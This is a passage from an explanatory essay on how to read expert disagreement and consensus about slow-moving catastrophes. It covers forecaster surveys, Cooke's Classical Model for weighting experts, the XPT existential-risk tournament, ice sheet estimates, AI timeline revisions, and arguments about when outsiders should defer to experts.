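The identity also holds for yes-or-no questions, where a forecast of probability p has variance p(1 − p). If ten experts all put the chance of a disaster at 50%, they agree perfectly and the total variance is 0.25, the highest possible. If five say 10% and five say 90%, the total is still 0.25, with 0.09 from individual uncertainty and 0.16 from disagreement. The pooled probability is 50% in both cases. Further research looks more promising in the second case, because half the experts must be badly wrong and somebody may be able to find out which half.

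In practice, individual uncertainty can be much larger than disagreement. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) applies the identity to the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, in which economists estimate how likely various levels of inflation are. When their average forecast is at the bank's 2% target, individual uncertainty makes up nine-tenths of the total. When they expect inflation below the target, they disagree more, but each is just as confident.

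### Does disagreement rise with uncertainty?

Many surveys collect only best guesses, so economists have often used disagreement among forecasters as a proxy for uncertainty. *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (Zarnowitz and Lambros, 1987) tested this with an American survey that asked for both best guesses and probabilities. The spread of best guesses tended to understate the uncertainty the forecasters stated, and the two were only modestly correlated.

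Later studies conflict on when disagreement tracks uncertainty. Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng found in 2010 that it did so only in calm periods, according to Rich and Tracy's 2017 review, *The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction*. A British study found almost the reverse, with little connection between the two until its data included the financial crisis. On either finding, a planner would need to know whether a period was calm before treating disagreement as a sign of uncertainty.

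Rich and Tracy then studied individual forecasters in the European survey, which has about 50 respondents each quarter. They found hardly any connection between how unsure forecasters were and how far their forecasts were from everyone else's. Some forecasters gave wide ranges in every survey and others gave narrow ones, so uncertainty depended largely on the person, while disagreement depended more on when the survey was taken.

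Disagreement among forecasters has some value as a signal. Dovern, Fritsche and Slacalek (2009), in *Disagreement Among Forecasters in G7 Countries*, found that forecasts of output, spending and unemployment were about 40% further apart during recessions. But disagreement that widens during a recession comes too late to give much warning of it.

Forecasters can also agree because none of them has recent information. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) calls this the "stale-consensus effect". Suppose economic growth tends to return to 2% a year, with half of any gap closing each year. One economist thinks growth is now 0% and another thinks it is 4%. Their forecasts are 1% and 3% for next year, and 1.75% and 2.25% for three years ahead. They disagree by four points about growth now but by only half a point about growth in three years, even though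 the three-year forecasts are less reliable because unpredictable events have more time to affect growth.

Long-range forecasts of catastrophe may converge for a similar reason. Tetlock's specialists and generalists disagreed widely about the risk of nuclear war within ten years, but hardly at all about the risk within a century. They are unlikely to have known more about the century than about the decade.

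Experts who state their uncertainty can all understate it. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024) compares the European survey's probabilities with actual inflation. On average, the economists gave a 0.9% chance to the highest range on the form, but inflation was in that range in 6.7% of quarters. Those quarters probably all belong to the surge of 2021–23, so this is closer to one large miss than to several. Neither part of the identity could have revealed this miss beforehand, because both come from what the experts believe.

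### Are panels that agree more accurate?

Testing whether agreement goes with accuracy requires many panels and questions with known answers. Cooke, whose data showed how closely experts' errors correlate, also ran this test, using 40 panels with 698 experts in total. The experts estimated 586 quantities whose true values the organisers knew or later learned. For each quantity, an expert gave a best guess and a range they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value. Experts scored well for "statistical accuracy" if about nine in ten of their ranges contained the true value and about half of their best guesses were too high.

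Cooke counted two experts as agreeing on a question if both their ranges contained the true value or both missed it. Within each panel, he checked whether the experts who agreed most with their colleagues were also the most accurate. The correlation averaged −0.08 across the 40 panels, so agreement did not predict accuracy.

That average combines strong correlations in both directions. Experts who agreed with the rest of their panel did better when most of its members were accurate and worse when most were inaccurate. The correlation between a panel's overall accuracy and the effect of agreement was 0.68.

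Simple counting explains most of this. If eight of ten experts give ranges that contain the truth, the two who differ are wrong, but if eight miss it, the two who differ are right. Agreeing with the majority is therefore a good sign only when the majority is right, which the planner doesn't yet know. Cooke calls the result "hardly surprising", but adds that it is probably not what people who trust scientific consensus hoped to hear. His measure can be calculated only once the answers are known, so it can test whether agreement matters, but planners can't use it to judge a forecast in advance.

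Comparisons between whole panels were inconclusive, since none of the relationships was strong. Panels whose best guesses fell on both sides of the truth tended to have better statistical accuracy, but the averages of their best guesses tended to have larger percentage errors.

Rich and Tracy found that economists whose forecasts were furthest from the others' were usually less accurate, which seems to contradict Cooke. Both results can be true if the economists' consensus was roughly right in most years. Rich and Tracy published their study before the inflation surge. During the surge, a forecast far above the rest would have been more accurate.

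Disagreement distorts a combined forecast more under some methods of combining than others. If nine experts estimate a quantity at 10 and one estimates it at a million, the average is more than 100,000. Extreme estimates like this are common enough that when Cooke and colleagues averaged the best guesses in 49 panels, the mean error was 1,472 times the true value. Pooling the experts' probability distributions and taking the median reduced the error to 3.8 times the true value, and giving more weight to experts who had done well on test questions reduced it to 2.2 times.

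Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, reports that adding experts, or adding more diverse ones, makes an average of best guesses worse. When experts give probabilities instead, both changes improve the panel's statistical accuracy. A planner with a divided panel should therefore ask for probabilities before seeking a compromise.

### Four months of argument about catastrophe

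The XPT's organisers tested whether experts agree more after hearing one another's reasons, using forecasts that nobody can score for decades. Clancy (2024) describes the process in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers next combined superforecaster teams with expert teams, and finally showed everyone the other teams' forecasts and arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage, and most spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

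The next table gives median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
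| Engineered germ kills over 1% of people | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
| Natural germ kills over 1% of people | 3.62% | 8.14% | 2.2 |

The groups were furthest apart on AI in percentage points, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. They disagreed almost as much about extinction by nuclear war as about extinction by AI when the gap is measured as a ratio. People who gave high figures for one danger also tended to give high figures for the others, so part of the disagreement seems to come from a general view of how fragile humanity is, rather than from knowledge of computers or viruses.

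Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuasive arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, note that this would be puzzling if people weighed evidence as Bayes' theorem prescribes. They think it more likely that participants looked for evidence that supported their existing views, and did so more freely when they could not be embarrassed by a wrong forecast for decades. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Those people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

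This explanation fits the worried side better, because Karger and colleagues' evidence is about people with high estimates. Superforecasters could equally have relied too much on assuming that dramatic changes rarely happen by the deadline, a habit that had won them earlier tournaments.

Some participants had a simpler explanation, that the debate was not very good. They exchanged written comments with mostly anonymous teammates, often waited more than a week for a reply, and found many of the notes hasty. About half of the experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Team loyalties may also have made people less willing to change their minds.

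The experts were not a fair sample of their fields either. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement consider human extinction an urgent problem. Experts who already worried about extinction may have been more willing to spend months discussing it, so the tournament's 20% is weak evidence of what experts in general believe.

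Experts may also disagree because some are more familiar with the arguments than others. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety research were the least concerned. This could be because learning about the dangers made people worry, but people who were already worried also had more reason to learn about them.

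Wording can have an even larger effect. When the organisers asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", the estimates were about a million times lower than when they asked for percentages. People who work with probabilities are probably less affected, but nobody had tested this on the tournament's participants. Small percentages from any survey could partly reflect the format in which it asked for answers.

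In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller and more intensive debate, in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics discussed their differences for eight weeks. This narrowed the gap between the groups only slightly. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The groups were much closer about the next thousand years, over which the sceptics gave a 30% chance of very bad outcomes involving AI and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon such outcomes might happen.

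### When more research widens the range

Experts became less sure of their forecasts for ice sheets as research advanced, though people usually expect the opposite. In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Jonathan Bamber and colleagues asked 22 specialists how much melting in Greenland and Antarctica would raise the sea. They used expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining and combining probabilities, and gave more weight to specialists who did well on test questions.

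| Warming by 2100 | Middle estimate of the rise from ice sheets | Level with a 5% chance of being exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

Bamber and colleagues concluded that experts' uncertainty had grown since the IPCC's 2013 report, despite better satellites, measurements and models. The main reason was doubt about how fast the ice could flow and break up. In 2016, for instance, two American scientists had proposed that tall ice cliffs might collapse under their own weight, which could make Antarctica lose ice much faster than was possible in earlier models. Specialists disagreed about whether this was convincing.

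A wider pooled range can come from more disagreement, more individual doubt or both, and the finding does not separate the two. The IPCC's 2007 range was narrow partly because of what it left out. Specialists who learn of a new process that they cannot yet calculate should become less certain, so the wider range was not a sign that the field had gone backwards. A planner who treated the narrower range as the more expert one would have built the sea wall too low for the risks that specialists later recognised.

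### When forecasters move together

The AI Futures Project, a small research organisation, regularly estimates when AI will be able to replace the people who develop it. In 2026 a group of its forecasters all moved their estimates in the same direction within three months. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one member brought forward his middle estimate for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and a colleague moved his by a similar amount. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead barely changed their dates in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and wrote that they felt "somewhat more confident".

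In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Previously, even the member who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. The main reason for the change was a report from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. From METR's figures, they calculated that AI was already making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In August, they had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4% even in their most aggressive forecast.

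Other forecasters also revised their forecasts. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported on experts who thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, and the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

People who receive the same strong evidence should all respond to it, so moving together is not a mistake in itself. However, six authors who rely mainly on one report do not provide six independent reasons to expect the same date. They used several methods to calculate dates between February 2027 and mid-2028, but a number of these methods draw on the same recent evidence about Anthropic. If METR's estimate is too high, most of the dates will be too early.

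A well-calibrated forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of their own next revision, because anyone who expects to be more worried next year has reason to be more worried now. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that forecasters are reacting too slowly. In 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier three times. These are too few revisions to tell slow reactions from chance.

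Earlier AI forecasts show that groups can disagree and still all be wrong in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with about 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven in September 2026.

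If a planner had used the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts as the two ends of the range of likely outcomes, the actual outcome would usually have fallen outside it. By Todd's account, the leaders of AI companies were the main group whose forecasts were too high, and only slightly. Many people had discounted those forecasts because the leaders had an interest in high expectations. That was a good reason to give the forecasts less weight, but not to leave them out of the range.

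### Reading disagreement about collapse

When forecasts differ, the gap between them sets a minimum on how wrong at least one of them must be. If superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 1% and experts put it at 6%, at least one group is wrong by a factor of about 2.4 or more, whatever the right figure is. Agreement doesn't limit the error, because if both groups had said 1%, the right figure could still have been 0.01% or 20%.

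A planner need not wait for experts to agree before acting on a danger. A precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it prevents is worth taking if the chance of that loss is above 10%. The XPT's superforecasters put the chance of a global catastrophe at 9% and its experts put it at 20%, so the superforecasters would narrowly reject such a precaution and the experts would accept it. A planner who trusts both groups equally should use the average, 14.5%, and take the precaution. If it cost only a fiftieth of the loss, both groups would support it, and their disagreement would not affect the decision.

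Disagreement about the worst outcomes can matter much more. Clancy used the XPT's forecasts to ask whether faster scientific progress is desirable, since it might help someone engineer a deadly virus. He calculated that the experts' forecasts implied a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' did. With the superforecasters' figures, the benefits to health and income outweigh the danger unless one places an enormous value on the distant future. In one version of his model, the experts' figures reverse that result if one values the future at more than about 100 years of present welfare. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but it is too early to tell from the tournament whether they are right.

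Some disagreements about collapse are only about what the word means. The XPT avoided this by defining each event, but most public statements about collapse do not define the term.

Even experts who share a definition of catastrophe may give different forecasts only because they disagree about what governments will do. Suppose two experts agree that the chance of collapse is 50% if governments do nothing and 5% if they act. One thinks there is a 90% chance that governments will act, so puts the overall risk at 9.5%. The other thinks the chance is 20%, so puts the risk at 41%. Asking each expert for the probability with and without action would reveal that they agree about the danger, and would give governments the figures they need to decide what to do.

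## How can an outsider tell a sound consensus from an unsound one?

Most people who have to act on a consensus about danger cannot judge the evidence behind it. They can accept the consensus or look for signs that it deserves less trust than usual. Writers on rationality disagree about which is wiser, mainly because they disagree about whether outsiders can tell when experts are likely to be wrong.

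### Deferring and disagreeing

In *Common sense as a prior*, Beckstead (2013) advises people to believe what a broad group of trustworthy people would believe if they had the same evidence and were trying to be accurate. Its members should show signs of good judgement that many others would accept, because people who choose their own favourites tend to choose those who share their blind spots. As a rough guide, Beckstead suggests the top tenth of people with an Ivy League education or its equivalent. Such people usually defer to physicists about physics and doctors about medicine, so elite opinion often follows expert opinion.

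Beckstead accepts that this elite is often wrong, but asks whether the person who wants to disagree with it is wrong less often. Mizrahi (2013), in *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are Weak Arguments*, objects that experts are only slightly more accurate than chance. But the undergraduates in Tetlock's first study did far worse than chance, so even weak experts would have guided them better than their own opinions did. Winning an argument is also weak evidence of being right. Beckstead imagines the world's cleverest creationist debating an ordinary high school student who believes in evolution. The student would lose but should hardly change his mind, because he knows that other people could have beaten the creationist.

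Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the dangers of AI, thinks outsiders can sometimes do better than experts. His book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) argues that bad incentives can make institutions fail in predictable ways. In the opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, Yudkowsky, who is not an economist, discusses his belief that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money. Aaronson's *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky* explains that an outsider could plausibly be right in such a case because even officials who knew the critic was right would have found it hard to act. Share prices are different, because any investor who spots a mistake can profit from it.

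The Japanese example is weaker than it first looked. *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* disputes Yudkowsky's claim that the Bank of Japan's policy cost the country trillions of dollars in growth. The Bank began creating much more money in 2013, but over the next four years the economy grew by only about 1% a year after inflation. Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that the Bank did not go far enough, but in that case nobody has tested his claim.

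Gregory Lewis thinks people should defer almost entirely to an idealised expert consensus. In the discussion of his essay *In defence of epistemic modesty*, he points out that Yudkowsky's view holds only if experts are badly wrong fairly often and outsiders can tell when. One famous success cannot show that outsiders have this ability. A fair test would need a dated list of all their disagreements with experts, including those in which the outsiders were wrong.

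Beckstead expects people to try harder to be accurate when mistakes would hurt them, but not necessarily when the consequences are far in the future. This is an important concession to Yudkowsky's side, because it suggests that Beckstead's advice may be least reliable for slow catastrophes. But people can distrust experts without believing the opposite of what they say. Someone who learned in 2006 that IMF economists feared for their careers had reason to ignore the IMF's reassurance and consider how often banking crises happen, but no reason to predict one.

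Deference can also distort a consensus. *In defence of epistemic modesty* gives an example, in which Adam thinks a disaster is 80% likely and Beatrice thinks it is 40% likely. Beatrice moves halfway towards Adam and says 60%. Charlie's own estimate is 40%, but he averages it with the two figures he has heard and also says 60%. Their three original estimates average only 53%. Charlie's figure is higher because he has in effect counted Adam's opinion one and a half times. People can avoid this by stating their own impression separately from the view they would act on.

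### What an outsider can check

Hallquist's *Trusting Expert Consensus* (2013) suggests deferring more to experts as the majority grows. Under this rule, near-unanimous agreement should outweigh nearly anything a non-expert thinks they know. A majority of around 70% is strong evidence, but good arguments can outweigh it, and when experts are evenly divided, non-experts can often form their own opinions. The rule relies heavily on agreement, which did not predict accuracy within Cooke's panels.

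Hallquist adds that people should discount expert opinions they could have predicted from facts unrelated to whether those opinions are true. For example, about 73% of philosophers are atheists, but 72% of specialists in the philosophy of religion believe in God. Hallquist says most of these specialists were religious before they chose the subject, so their agreement is weak evidence that God exists. The study of a particular disaster may similarly attract people who already fear it.

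Vridar's *When trusting the expert consensus is wrong* (2013) applies this test to one of Hallquist's own conclusions. Hallquist accepts that Jesus existed, partly because most non-religious biblical scholars think so. Vridar replies that nearly all of them used to be believers, and that the field had assumed the answer without properly investigating it. Whoever is right about Jesus, outsiders should ask whether experts have studied the question at all. For example, the British committee that left asbestos off its list of hazards in 1906 had no systematic study of asbestos workers to rely on.

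But suspicion of motives can go too far. Inshore fishers had a stake in the Keats review's conclusions about the northern cod, but that did not justify ignoring calculations that government scientists could check.

A record of scored forecasts is the best-supported sign of reliability. In the Good Judgment Project, people who forecast well on half the questions usually did well on the other half, and groups of economists chosen for their good records beat the full panel. A bad record is useful too. Loungani had shown by 2001 that private forecasters almost never predicted recessions a year ahead, so an outsider in 2006 could have known not to be reassured by their forecasts of growth. But no comparable evidence exists for forecasts several decades ahead.

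The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to check that a claim lies within the group's field. Tetlock's specialists beat generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting border changes. A commenter on *Common sense as a prior* gives an example of relying on the wrong kind of expert. Several film studios chose Blu-ray discs over a rival format because of a copy protection system that, according to an industry analyst, would take ten years to crack. Someone broke it a month after the first discs to use it came out. A claim outside the group's field is therefore a warning sign, but the economists, cod scientists and demographers who made the errors described earlier were all working in their own fields.

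It is harder to assess whether experts are free to dissent. Experiments show that people who see one another's answers can come to agree without becoming more accurate, though in other experiments discussion improved accuracy. The evidence that fear of speaking out distorts real assessments comes mainly from inquiries after a failure, like the one at the IMF. Dellsén, in *Consensus versus Unanimity*, asks what outsiders should make of the fact that about 97% of climate scientists, rather than all of them, accept that humans are warming the planet. A few open dissenters may make the majority more credible, because they show that experts are free to disagree.

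The case for independent lines of evidence rests on probability theory and on cases whose outcomes were already known, such as ozone loss and the northern cod. The case for early indicators, meaning observations due soon that could show a claim to be false, also relies on hindsight, which makes it easy to see which indicator mattered. Cattell's forecast had such an indicator in the Scottish intelligence tests of 1947, but the deadline in the scientists' warning of 1992 did not provide one. Nobody appears to have tested either check, or Vickers's criteria for lasting scientific facts, on a set of consensuses chosen before their outcomes were known.

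### Cooke's Classical Model

Experts on slow catastrophes rarely have a record on the question that matters, but an organiser can test them on related questions. Roger Cooke developed a way of doing this in the 1980s, which he called the Classical Model. Officials have since used it on subjects such as nuclear safety and the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. It works as follows:

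1. An analyst prepares calibration questions, usually ten or more, from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers or will learn them later.
2. For these questions and the ones the planner cares about, each expert gives a low figure, a best guess and a high figure. The truth should fall below the low figure 5% of the time and above the high figure 5% of the time.
3. The analyst uses the calibration questions to score each expert's statistical accuracy and informativeness. Narrower ranges are more informative.
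4. The analyst multiplies the two scores and weights the experts in proportion to the result. Experts with very poor accuracy may get no weight.
5. The analyst uses these weights to combine the experts' probability distributions for the planner's questions.

An expert's statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, miss the ideal pattern by at least as much as this expert did. The next table gives an example with ten calibration questions, using the standard approximation for the score.

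| | Truth below the low figure | Between low figure and best guess | Between best guess and high figure | Above the high figure | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal average | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Expert B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.014 |

If both experts' ranges are equally informative, A gets 98% of the weight. Halving the width of B's ranges would roughly double B's informativeness, but A would still get about 96%. Experts therefore gain little by giving ranges that are too narrow.

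The final step combines whole distributions because averaging the ends of the ranges can give absurd answers. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, give the example of two experts whose ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely, while combining the distributions keeps both original ranges as possibilities.

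*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed 530 experts on 49 panels. About three-quarters of the experts failed a standard test of statistical accuracy. These panels produced the average errors given earlier, 2.2 times the true value with performance weights and 3.8 times with equal weights.

A few enormous errors have a large effect on those averages, so the usual advantage of performance weighting is smaller than they suggest. Measured by the geometric mean, which limits the effect of extreme errors, the errors from equal weighting were only about 13% larger than those from performance weighting. Performance-weighted forecasts came within a tenth of the true value in 94 of 569 cases, compared with 81 for equally weighted forecasts. These comparisons are also biased in favour of performance weighting, because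 the same questions were used to set the weights and test the results.

Cooke and colleagues therefore ran a fairer test. They used about 80% of each panel's calibration questions to set the weights and the rest to score the forecasts. Performance weighting had the better combined score in 42 of the 49 panels. Its advantage came from narrower ranges, but its statistical accuracy was lower, averaging 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. Planners who worry most about extreme outcomes might reasonably prefer the wider ranges from equal weighting.

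Critics including the statisticians Kevin Wilson and Robert Winkler have questioned whether differences in accuracy between experts persist. To test this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. Of the 49 real panels, 20 had higher average accuracy than 95% of their shuffled versions, compared with the two or three expected if only luck separated the experts. Luck alone is therefore a poor explanation, although it might account for the differences in about a fifth of the panels. The test also can't distinguish a poor expert from a good one having a bad day, because a bad day could affect all of that person's answers.

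The weights can also be unstable. A 2018 study of ice sheets used 20 experts and 16 calibration questions. When Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights with every possible set of 13 questions, only eight experts ever received weight. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on which questions they left out.

The Classical Model's main weakness for slow catastrophes is that its calibration questions must have answers the analyst can learn soon. An expert who knows how fast a glacier moved last year may have little idea how it will move in 2090. In the XPT, accuracy on short-run questions was almost unrelated to people's estimates of long-run risk. The model is probably more useful for identifying experts whose ranges are much too narrow, since overconfidence seems likely to carry over to longer forecasts.

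The method also takes time and needs an analyst who knows statistics well. But planners have no obvious shortcut, because, as Cooke wrote in *Resources*, good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status.

### Acting before experts agree

Even a sound consensus protects people only if someone acts on it. In *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?*, Muehlhauser (2013) asked whether political and business leaders would handle human-level AI well without special efforts. His answer, in a follow-up, *Elites and AI*, was "probably not". He had set out a hopeful argument, based on one by Carl Shulman, that leaders act when they can see a danger coming, as they did with asteroids, and that AI would probably give visible signs. This did not reassure him, because elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning.

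One commenter on the follow-up cited a "law of slow-moving disasters", which says that people have time to notice and fix slow dangers. The restrictions on CFCs fit this law, but the century-long delay in acting on asbestos does not.

Governments don't need to wait for experts to agree. On average, a precaution saves more than it costs once the probability of the loss exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. If the precaution would prevent a loss 50 times its cost, that threshold is 2%. If it would prevent only half that loss, the threshold is 4%.

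Waiting for more research makes sense if a precaution will work nearly as well later. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 50 if taken now, but only half that loss after the ten years of research needed to settle whether the danger is real. If the danger has a 10% chance of being real, acting now is worth 0.1 × 50 − 1, or 4, on average. Waiting is worth 0.1 × (25 − 1), or 2.4, because the planner pays for the precaution only if the danger is real. In this example, acting now is better whenever the probability is above about 3.8%. Delay did serious harm with CFCs, which stay in the air for decades. It would have done much less harm in the swine flu scare of 1976, when officials could have made the vaccine and stored it.

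Critics object that this rule would approve far too many precautions. Caplan (2016) challenged people who fear one particular disaster to explain why it worries them so much more than all the others. Errors in estimating probabilities make the problem worse. Suppose officials consider 1,000 dangers, each with a 1% chance of causing a loss of 50, and preventing each one costs 1. No precaution is worthwhile, because each prevents an average loss of only 0.5. But if officials mistakenly put a quarter of the dangers at 3%, each of those 250 precautions will appear to prevent an average loss of 1.5, and officials will approve them all. Together these will cost 250 and prevent average losses of only 125.

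Exaggerating the loss has a similar effect. If campaigners convince officials that a disaster would cause a loss of 5,000 instead of 50, the threshold falls to 0.02%, and hardly anyone can tell a risk of 0.02% from one of 0.002%.

The objection is a good reason not to apply the rule to every alarming estimate. Planners should first adjust the estimate toward the base rate, especially if the warning fails the checks above. They should also count the harm a precaution would do, which eugenicists mostly ignored. If they can't afford every precaution that passes, they should start with those that prevent the most harm for their cost.

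Yudkowsky responded to Caplan by listing the claims behind his own warning about AI and asking which of them Caplan denied. Outsiders can examine other warnings in the same way. If a disaster requires five things to be true, and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33%, which is much lower than 80% but still far above a 2% threshold.
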